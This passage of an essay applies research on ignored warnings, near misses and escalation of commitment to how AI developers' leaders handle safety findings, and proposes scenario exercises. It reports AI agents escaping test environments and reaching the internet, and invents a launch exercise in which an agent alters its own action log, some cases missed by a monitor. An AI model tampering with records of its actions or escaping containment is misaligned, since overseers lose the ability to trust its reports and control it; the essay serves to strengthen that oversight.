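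These studies partly measured hesitation, such as how long a participant took to respond, and a pause of a few seconds is much less serious than leaving thirty reopened accounts out of a summary. Safety leads also report bad news as part of their job, which may make it easier for them than it was for the students and commuters in these studies.

### Managers who hear a warning and carry on

Researchers who study failing software projects call it the "deaf effect" when a manager receives a warning and does not heed it. In Cuellar, Keil and Johnson's *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), participants in a role-play heard bad news about a project and had to decide whether to continue. Those who thought the report was relevant were willing to change course. How relevant the report seemed depended on the reporter's credibility and gender.

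*The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) followed this with a laboratory experiment. Participants ignored bad news when the reporter did not seem credible, or when reporting it was not part of that person's job. They saw such a report as less relevant and the project as less risky, and then continued the project. Among these decision-makers, men were less likely than women to see the risk and more willing to take it; the 2006 result concerned the reporter's gender.

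In the hospital example, the best-informed critic of the card checks might work on the sign-up team, which has no safety duties. These results suggest that an executive would be more likely to dismiss that employee than a red-teamer with the same facts. The executive would have some reason to, because specialists' warnings are often better founded, but testing the claim would take only an afternoon and would be more reliable than judging it by the employee's job title. A safety lead could repeat the test and report the result under their own name, so that the finding comes from someone whose job is to report such things.

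*An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (Cuellar, 2009) found that managers are also more likely to ignore a report when they have an illusion of control, overestimating their power to steer the project out of trouble, or when they feel that the workplace is highly political. Managers who think every report serves someone's interests can dismiss a true one as office politics.

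A manager's relationship with the messenger may also matter. Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), in *Collaborative partner or opponent*, predicted that managers would heed a messenger they saw as a partner and ignore one they saw as an opponent. *Can nudging with descriptive norms help internal auditors stop runaway information systems* builds on this idea by recommending that internal auditors, who often struggle to get managers to listen, both word their warnings better and develop a partnership with the manager.

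That advice is hard to reconcile with the independence that the EU's Code of Practice and most safety engineers call for in whoever checks a risk. An auditor can become a partner by being useful and fair, or by raising fewer objections. To tell which has happened, a company would need to count the serious problems its auditors missed or left out, as well as how often managers accept their warnings.

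Mark Keil worked on the 2006, 2014 and 2016 studies, and Michael Cuellar worked on two of those and the dissertation. The results are consistent with each other, but they would be more convincing if an independent group replicated them.

### Lucky escapes that look like successes

The shuttle engineers came to see damaged O-rings as normal because each shuttle that had them returned safely. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested whether people generally worry less about a risk after luck has spared them harm. Participants judged people who had escaped harm by luck much as they judged people who had succeeded, and they made riskier choices after near-misses. Some of the studies included NASA staff.

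Dillon and Tinsley kept the statistical risk separate from the feeling of safety. In their second experiment, both groups saw data on failures, but only one also read a paragraph about near misses. If that group then took more risk, its members could not justify it by a lower failure rate, because the near misses had changed only how dangerous the situation felt.

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells leaders the true failure rate, so an incident that causes no serious harm can justify some reassurance. Suppose a company thinks an AI agent that escapes its sealed environment will do serious harm either 10 or 50 per cent of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. Its best estimate is 30 per cent. After three escapes without serious harm, the estimate should fall to about 16 per cent.

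But those escapes also show that the test environment doesn't reliably contain the agents. If the company used to expect one escape in 100 tests and now expects three, the risk of serious harm per test has risen from 0.3 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, even though the estimated chance that an escape causes serious harm has fallen from 30 per cent to 16 per cent. A leader who noticed only that nothing bad had happened would think that the tests had become safer. This may have happened at OpenAI in May 2026, when a team saw agents reach the internet without permission, but the company has not published how dangerous the team thought this was.

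Near misses can lead to complacency or to action, depending on how people interpret them. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined this using situations such as an approaching hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and made riskier decisions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect.

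An incident report can therefore influence its readers by what it puts first. The same event could be accurately described as "The agents reached the internet but did no damage" or as "The agents reached the internet and found two passwords, which had expired the week before." The second description shows that a disaster almost happened, whereas the first shows only that none occurred. An executive can also learn from the second what the company was relying on, and whether that was a safeguard or luck.

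### Warnings about one's own decision

Executives often receive a warning about something they have already approved. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) suggested that people put more money into a failing project when they chose it themselves, a pattern psychologists call escalation of commitment. In the experiment, 240 business students played a financial executive at a company in decline. Some chose which of two product lines would get an extra $10m, while others were told that someone else had chosen. They then saw five years of results and divided another $20m between the two lines. When the chosen line had done badly, students who had picked it themselves gave it far more than students who had not.

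Attempts to replicate the experiment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated it with 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation. Participants invested more in the more promising product, regardless of who had made the first choice. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support. FORRT's replication database entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists another mixed result from 2022. Białek and colleagues also mention three earlier attempts.

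| Test | Setting | Did people escalate? |
|---|---|---|
| Staw, 1976 | Business students | Yes |
| Armstrong and others, 1993 | Marketing decisions | No |
| Schoorman and others, 1994 | Simulated managerial decisions | Yes |
| Pedell and others, 2017 | German and Chinese participants | Only the Germans |
| Białek and colleagues, 2021 | Polish speakers, mostly aged 18 to 35 | No |
| Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2022 | Two experiments | Mixed |
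| *A Replication and Extension*, 2025 | Plan registered in advance | Partly |

The Polish study could have missed a small effect. With its full sample split into two equal groups, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. But escalation concerns people whose product failed, who were about half the sample. Among them, a difference had to be about 0.37 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person who made the first choice would invest more than a randomly chosen person who did not about 60 per cent of the time.

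Białek and colleagues also left out the short written justification that Staw had asked for from the students who made the first choice. They thought it might make it hard to separate the effect of responsibility from the effect of thinking harder about the choice. If Staw's students escalated because writing a justification committed them to their choice, escalation would still be a concern at AI developers, where executives put their names to published reasons for going ahead.

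People who put more money into a failing decision may not be avoiding bad news. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) reports four experiments at the University of Göttingen. In the first three, participants could choose further information before they reinvested, and those responsible for the failing decision looked for opposing evidence as much as other participants did. But in the last two experiments, those responsible judged the evidence for reinvesting more favourably than others did, which partly explained why they invested more.

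An executive who reads the dissent and asks for both sides may therefore still discount it unfairly without realizing. Schultze and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that this happens because people pay more attention to evidence against their views than to evidence for them, and so find more faults in the opposing evidence. Performance reviews that check whether leaders read the dissent would miss this. A company could instead ask a second executive, who had no part in the original approval, to judge the strength of the new evidence before hearing the first executive's opinion.

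Experience may reverse the effect in some professions. Garland (1990) asked geologists whether to pay for another oil well after a series of dry ones. The more dry wells there had been, the less willing they were to drill another and the less likely they thought it was to produce oil. Students showed the same tendency, but it was so small that it could have been due to chance. A dry well is clear evidence about the ground nearby, and geologists learn to act on it. Leaders at AI developers get such clear evidence far less often, because a model with a hidden flaw can work well for months.

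Observers can also reward persistence. In experiments by Umphres (2020) with 2,754 American adults, participants rated decision-makers who persisted after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. The preference reversed when there had been no earlier investment. A leader who halts a costly training run may therefore expect to look weak to staff and investors, even when halting is right. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic presented their pauses as signs of responsibility, which may have made the companies look less weak.

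### Accountability for the reasons

Requiring executives to explain their judgments might help if they assess evidence unfairly. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when this kind of requirement reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse, and finds that it helps under fairly narrow conditions. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also care more about accuracy and how they reached their decision than about a particular outcome.

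A chief executive who reviews a safety case two weeks before a launch does not meet the first condition, because the launch plan already assumes approval. The condition about the audience's views is also hard to meet when the board has discussed the launch for months. A board committee could better meet both conditions by telling the chief executive at the start of a training run that it will ask for reasons, and by keeping its opinion private until it has them.

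*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe and colleagues, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several clues. In simple tasks, where each clue counted separately, participants who had to account for how they judged did better than those who had to account for the result. They had no such advantage in tasks where the meaning of one clue depended on another.

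The steps of a safety case often depend on one another in this way, as the filter and the account rules did in the hospital example. A leader could explain each step carefully and still miss how the steps combine.

In Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999), staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress what was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. The participants were professionals doing a version of their own job, so the result is more relevant to executives than most experiments with students.

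J. Scott Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management* gives an extreme example of what people may do in a managerial role. Armstrong gave groups the case of a drug company whose product, Panalba, was dangerous. None of the 57 groups in the standard version took the drug off the market, and about 79 per cent acted to prevent its removal, a decision that 97 per cent of people who answered a questionnaire called irresponsible. The groups knew of the danger and had little reason to doubt it. Armstrong blamed the managerial role and tried to change it so that managers would feel responsible to everyone with an interest in the firm, not only its owners.

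### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

A company can also bring disagreement into the decision by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's view whatever their own opinion. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), an extract from her book, describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant saw arguments attributed to three other people, which the researchers had written in advance. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third agreed too in some groups and argued for a high award in others.

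All participants were given the same arguments, but some believed the dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for the opposing case. Participants then listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted these thoughts and noted which were the participants' own. The devil's advocate mostly prompted people to find more support for what they already thought, while the sincere dissenter did more to make them consider other possibilities.

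One explanation is that participants did not know what the devil's advocate really believed, so Nemeth's group ran a second experiment in which some participants learned the advocate's true position. That position either matched the assigned argument or contradicted it. This time the researchers also counted and graded the solutions participants proposed. Sincere dissent still worked better than any version of the devil's advocate, including one who believed the assigned argument.

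This is directly relevant to OpenAI's dissent report. If a manager assigns someone to write the criticism, the leaders who read it may treat it as a formality and become more confident in the safety case. A report by an employee who has real doubts, and says so, should be more likely to be taken seriously. The company would have to find out who has doubts before it chooses the author.

Economic models of advocacy favour paying people to argue assigned sides, but they address a different question from Nemeth's experiments. Dewatripont and Tirole asked how to get people to search for evidence, whereas Nemeth fixed the evidence in advance and measured its effect on listeners. If an assigned critic opens thirty accounts in an afternoon, readers cannot dismiss that finding as role-play. A company could try to combine sincere dissent with an incentive to search by choosing a critic who has real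 doubts and rewarding that person for evidence that changes the decision.

### Tests of safety arguments on reviewers

There is very little experimental evidence on whether a structured safety argument helps anyone make a better decision, and the available studies address narrower questions. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts, who generally found such arguments useful for communicating about safety and managing safety issues across specialisms. They complained of poor tools and too few experienced people. The interviews can identify problems with the method, but the participants' approval is weak evidence that it improves decisions.

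Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, ran an experiment to test whether the notation that safety case writers use changes the structure of their arguments. He started from research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. If that is right, most of the responsibility for correcting this bias falls to reviewers, whom his experiment did not test.

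The most closely related study of readers comes from computer security. Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, gave two groups diagrams of possible attacks. One group's diagrams marked the risks in words and the other's in symbols. Both groups understood the diagrams equally well, but the group with symbols took 23 per cent less time per task. That saving would be useful to a busy executive, but the study tested only comprehension, and a reader can understand every part of an argument without noticing that its conclusion does not follow.

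Researchers could test this directly by giving one group of reviewers the hospital safety case, with its claim, steps and evidence laid out, and another group the same facts in an ordinary memo. They would count how many in each group noticed that step 3 rested on an opinion. If 30 per cent of the memo readers noticed, the researchers would need about 93 reviewers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 50 per cent among the safety case readers. Few AI developers have that many qualified reviewers to spare, so several would have to pool theirs or recruit safety engineers from other industries.

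## Scenario exercises that test how leaders would act

Most experiments on bad news used students and fictional companies. A scenario exercise, in which people make decisions in an invented but realistic situation, can have a developer's own executives work through the company's procedure. This can test whether leaders would do what a written policy expects of them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company's policy of December 2023, ended with two hypothetical scenarios. In one, testers forecast that a model will reach the "critical" level for hacking within six months. The Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence, the chief executive agrees to halt the model's development until there are safeguards, and the board does not overrule anyone. In the other, everyone also agrees. Neither scenario includes a launch date, a rival or a dispute over the test results.

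### Five default assumptions

Both cases rely on default assumptions about what the organisation would do. One is that the evidence will be clear, but in April 2025 OpenAI's testers could only report that a model felt slightly off. Another is that a finding will reach the decision-maker in time. At OpenAI in 2026, one team knew about the agents' message board about six weeks before the leaders who handled incidents did.

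People also assume that leaders will pause when they see a serious warning, and that someone will tell the board. OpenAI's directors complained that nobody had told them about the early test of GPT-4 in India. Finally, people assume that the company can reverse a release. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

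A policy can require each of these things, but only a real event or a rehearsal can show whether they happen. A rehearsal is safer, and the company can ask people afterwards what they knew.

### Games about races and governments

Most published exercises on AI examine how governments and companies would treat one another. *Intelligence Rising* typically has four teams representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A game lasts four to five hours, or about three in a shortened form. Ross Gruetzemacher, who created it with Shahar Avin and others, said their attempts to make it shorter had not worked. They also found in-person games more instructive than an online version. A company that wants to learn from an exercise with its executives should probably ask them for an afternoon.

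The designers have drawn lessons from 43 games over four years. Races between teams made the fictional world less stable, and teams often reached international agreements that were hard to maintain. These lessons come from the facilitators' experience, so they describe recurring patterns rather than how often each outcome occurred.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the effects of AI, runs a similar exercise. *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in 2025, was written by Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and others. It drew on roughly 25 exercises and comments from more than 100 people, according to a teaching guide to the scenario. One player has described two later sessions. In the first, the US government was more competent and more worried about AI than the players expected it to be in reality. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second,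 China was the worried government but had less leverage, and the AIs won easily.

The people who played AI companies in the second session mostly acted as they expected real companies to act. Such a game therefore cannot show whether a company would refuse to pause, though it can help explore what might follow a refusal.

RAND, an American research institute, has concentrated its exercises on governments. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Players acted as the president's senior security advisers, considered options from their staffs and recommended a response. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, also from RAND, covers three sessions about FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model that criminals used for cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released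 a model that anyone could download, with the same abilities and few safeguards.

The European players spent much of their time discussing when the attacks would amount to a national crisis instead of a routine problem. They also struggled because the state had publicly funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting their own failure. An executive who has already approved a model is in a similar position. But the players did not have to get a tester's finding past a safety lead and a head of product, which is about where several real warnings at AI developers stopped.

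### OpenAI's safety drills

OpenAI's 2023 framework came closer to this by calling for "safety drills". The company would practise its responses to fast-moving emergencies until they became "muscle memory", and test them against the pressures of its business and culture. The Safety Advisory Group was to call for the drills, with at least one a year recommended. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI developers manage risk, listed the drills among the framework's notable improvements on Anthropic's policy. However, OpenAI's leadership had the final say over the drills unless the board overruled it, so executives could refuse a drill meant to test them.

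The commitment lasted 16 months. The change log of the April 2025 framework includes the entry "Deprioritize safety drills", and OpenAI explained that it was turning to continuous red-teaming and assessment of its safeguards, which it considered more durable. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI describes a plan for responding to safety incidents, with procedures for judging their severity and notifying the right teams, but does not mention rehearsing it. The company has not published the result of any drill under the 2023 commitment, and outsiders do not know whether it held one. OpenAI could restore the drills in the rewrite of the older framework that Constantin reported in August 2026, but it has not announced that it will.

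Red-teaming is a poor substitute for a drill because it tests whether a safeguard holds, not what people do when it fails. In June 2026 OpenAI's monitoring tool correctly flagged the agents, but the on-call staff let the tests continue. The 2025 framework comes close to addressing this in one place, where it suggests that evidence of working oversight could include studies showing that people with the right expertise understand a monitor's alerts and act on them before significant harm occurs. Such a study would test the on-call staff but not the executives above them.

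OpenAI's later replay of the Hugging Face incident also tested its new monitoring software rather than its staff. The real escape in September was a better test of the staff. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the monitoring flagged that escape within 15 minutes and someone began reviewing it three minutes later, before the company paused its training.

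### Planning for the day after

AI developers do hold other exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios for the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely kind was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Their planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who confirmed that the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios. The spokesperson said OpenAI does not treat those scenarios as inevitable.

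The political planning may be sensible, but it starts after the harm has happened, so it does not test whether the same executives would have stopped the model a week earlier. OpenAI's exercises may test that too, but the company has not said who takes part, what they have to decide or what it has changed as a result.

### Carter Racing

Business schools have had students rehearse a launch decision for decades. Carter Racing, a case written by Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin in 1986, puts students in charge of a racing team that must decide whether to enter an important race. The team's engine has failed in 7 of its 24 races. A good result on television would attract sponsors, but another failure could drive them away. The day is unusually cold, and a mechanic suspects that cold causes the failures.

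Students see the temperatures for the seven races in which the engine failed, and these show no obvious pattern. They get the temperatures for the other 17 races only if their group asks. The full data show that the engine failed in all four races below 65°F (18°C) and in only three of the 20 warmer ones, and the forecast is about 40°F (4°C). The data come from the space shuttle's O-rings, and the teacher reveals at the end that the students have in effect decided whether to launch Challenger.

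Teachers who use the case report that most groups choose to race and that few ask for the missing figures. Because nobody dies in the story, a 29 per cent risk of failure may be worth taking for the prize, but the students are wrong to accept that figure on evidence that someone else selected.

In a 2003 experiment by Laura Kray and Adam Galinsky, groups did better on the case when they first read an unrelated story about how events might easily have turned out differently. They were more likely to look for evidence against their first opinion and to decide against racing. The story contained no information about engines, so the improvement came from how the groups approached the problem.

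### The premortem

A premortem also asks people to imagine a different outcome, and takes less than an hour. The psychologist Gary Klein described the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader tells the team that its plan has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have listed them all. The team uses the list to strengthen the plan.

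People can raise private doubts without seeming disloyal, because the leader has asked everyone to find faults. Asking everyone may also avoid part of the problem with devil's advocates, whose listeners tend to dismiss criticism they know was assigned. In the hospital example, a member of the sign-up team might have written that people whose accounts the company had closed came back with new cards.

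There is little experimental evidence. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He relied on a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, who examined the number and kinds of reasons people gave but did not test whether the reasons were correct. They also found that whether people thought of the event as certain mattered more than whether they placed it in the past or the future.

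In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan was worse than people thought, which the experiment did not measure. Even so, a premortem takes so little effort that a developer could reasonably hold one before every launch. But it only reveals what people fear might go wrong, and the developer would need an exercise to see what they would do about it.

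### A launch in nine days

The following exercise is invented, but its rules about who makes decisions come from OpenAI's 2025 framework. Under that framework, the chief executive can decide without waiting for the advisory group's recommendation.

The company plans to release an AI agent for office work in nine days. The agent keeps a log of its actions so that people can check them. In 12 of 400 test tasks, it went back and changed the log. The model already on sale did this in only 2 of 400. But in seven of the 12 cases, the agent's instructions included leaving the files tidy, which it could have taken as permission. If all 12 cases count, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1 per cent of the time. If only the other five count, the difference is smaller, and one that size would arise by chance about 45 per cent of the time.

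The company's executives play their own roles where possible. Each player gets a private sheet:

| Player | Power | Private information |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Writes up the finding | She wrote the instruction about tidiness and did not mean it to cover logs |
| Safety lead | Writes the one-page summary | The company's monitor missed 4 of the 12 cases |
| Chair of the advisory group | Recommends | Will see only the summary unless they ask for more |
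| Head of product | Advises | A large customer will leave if the launch slips by more than three weeks |
| Head of operations | Runs the service | Withdrawing the agent after launch would take four days |
| Chief executive | Decides | Has promised the launch date to investors |
| Chair of the board committee | Can review the decision | Knows nothing unless someone calls |

Each day lasts 25 minutes, so the exercise takes just under four hours. The executives also receive a dozen routine papers, because in real work they would have to divide their attention between a finding and other business. All messages go through one mailbox that records the time, and observers note who says what in conversation.

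A week before the exercise, the seven players and ten other employees independently write down predictions. They estimate the chance that the launch will go ahead on time, that the chief executive will see all 12 cases before deciding, and that the board committee will hear about them before the launch. They also guess how long a withdrawal would take. The chief executive writes down what evidence would justify a delay. The facilitator keeps the predictions sealed, because people who know a result tend to remember having expected it.

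Players receive three pieces of news during the game. Six days before the launch, a rival releases a similar agent at a lower price. The rival's release adds no evidence about the log, so if the chief executive now asks for stronger proof of danger, competition is probably the reason.

Four days before the launch, the tester writes a dissent. She explains what her instruction meant and asks for two more weeks of testing. She chooses whom to send it to, since that choice is part of what the company wants to learn.

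Two days before the launch, the engineers offer a partial fix, a short round of extra training that discourages the agent from changing its log. The agent then leaves the log alone in 100 new tasks. This is weak evidence that the fix worked, because if the true rate was only 5 in 400, there would be about a 28 per cent chance of seeing no changes in 100 tasks even if the training did nothing. The training might also have taught the agent to misreport its work somewhere else.

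The facilitator does not mark any decision as correct. Delay, release to a few customers and release on time could each be defensible, depending on the reasons. What the company keeps is a record of who learned what and when. One run might produce this:

| Fact | Who knew at the start | When the chief executive learned it | When the board committee learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changed 12 logs | Tester and safety lead | Eight days before launch, as "rare logging errors" | Never |
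| The instruction did not cover logs | Tester | Three days before, from the dissent | Never |
| The monitor missed four cases | Safety lead | Never | Never |
| Withdrawal would take four days | Head of operations | One day before, after approving the launch | Never |

### From the record to a new rule

Suppose 14 of the 17 people had thought it more likely than not that the committee would hear before the launch. In the discussion afterwards, the safety lead says the chair of the advisory group should have called, and the chair says that was the chief executive's job. The policy allowed any of them to call but didn't require it.

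The company can change that by adding one sentence saying who must call the committee, and within how many hours, when a model alters a record of its own actions. It can also add a line to the summary for cases the monitor missed, and let the tester correct the summary before it goes to leadership. It could require the head of operations to report how long a withdrawal took in a test before anyone approves a launch. Six months later, a new scenario with a different finding would show whether the committee is told in time.

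If the record instead showed that the chief executive had all four facts five days before the launch and went ahead because of the rival, better summaries would not help. The company would have to decide whether a launch over an unresolved dissent should need the committee's consent. If the record showed that the chief executive accepted the head of product's view that the tester was too cautious, the procedure should require a quick check. Someone could have rerun the seven disputed tasks with clearer instructions in an afternoon.

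### How far to trust the results

Players know that no customer will leave and no rival will really get ahead, so they lose nothing by pausing. They also know that colleagues are watching. A pause in the game is therefore only weak evidence of what a chief executive would do in a real case, but launching without asking about the log, even with no money at stake, gives more reason to worry. The record of who learned what is probably more reliable than the decision, because people have less reason to perform when they forward a message or forget to. But players who expect trouble may read every paper more closely than usual, so even a good record may make the company look better than it is.

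No study appears to have compared what executives at AI developers did in an exercise with what they later did in a real decision. A developer could start collecting that evidence by keeping the same record, with the same written predictions, for real launches. If warnings reached the chief executive in a day during exercises but took two weeks during launches, the company would know how much to discount the exercises.

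Small samples make it hard to estimate how often leaders would pause. If all four groups in a series paused, the true rate of launching could still be as high as about 53 per cent. Finding a weakness takes far fewer runs. A fault that appears in 30 per cent of runs has a 76 per cent chance of appearing at least once in four (1 − 0.7⁴), and a failure to make a necessary phone call needs fixing even if it happened only once. Developers could get larger samples by sharing scenarios, but each would have to reveal something about how it makes decisions.

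Designers can also build the answer into a scenario. In the two AI Futures sessions, changing which government was worried about AI changed who won, and someone had chosen that government in advance. In the nine-day exercise, the designer decides that the monitor missed four cases and that withdrawal takes four days. The company can use its own measured figures instead, and have the head of product check the scenario for bias before anyone plays it. It should also run some scenarios in which the alarm is false, because otherwise executives will learn that the right answer in an exercise is always to delay, and will give it without thinking.

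Staff can also complete a yearly drill and file the report without fixing the weaknesses it identified. In October 2016 the British government rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and found that its plans could not cope with a severe one. By June 2020, some months into the Covid-19 pandemic, it had fully dealt with only eight of the exercise's 22 lessons, according to the National Audit Office, which examines public spending.

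An AI developer could guard against this by giving each repair an owner and a deadline, and by sending the board committee the list with unfinished items at the top. It could also publish how many exercises it has held and how many repairs remain unfinished, which would reveal nothing about its models. OpenAI published neither number for its safety drills, so when it dropped them in 2025, outsiders could not tell whether the drills had been useful or had ever taken place.
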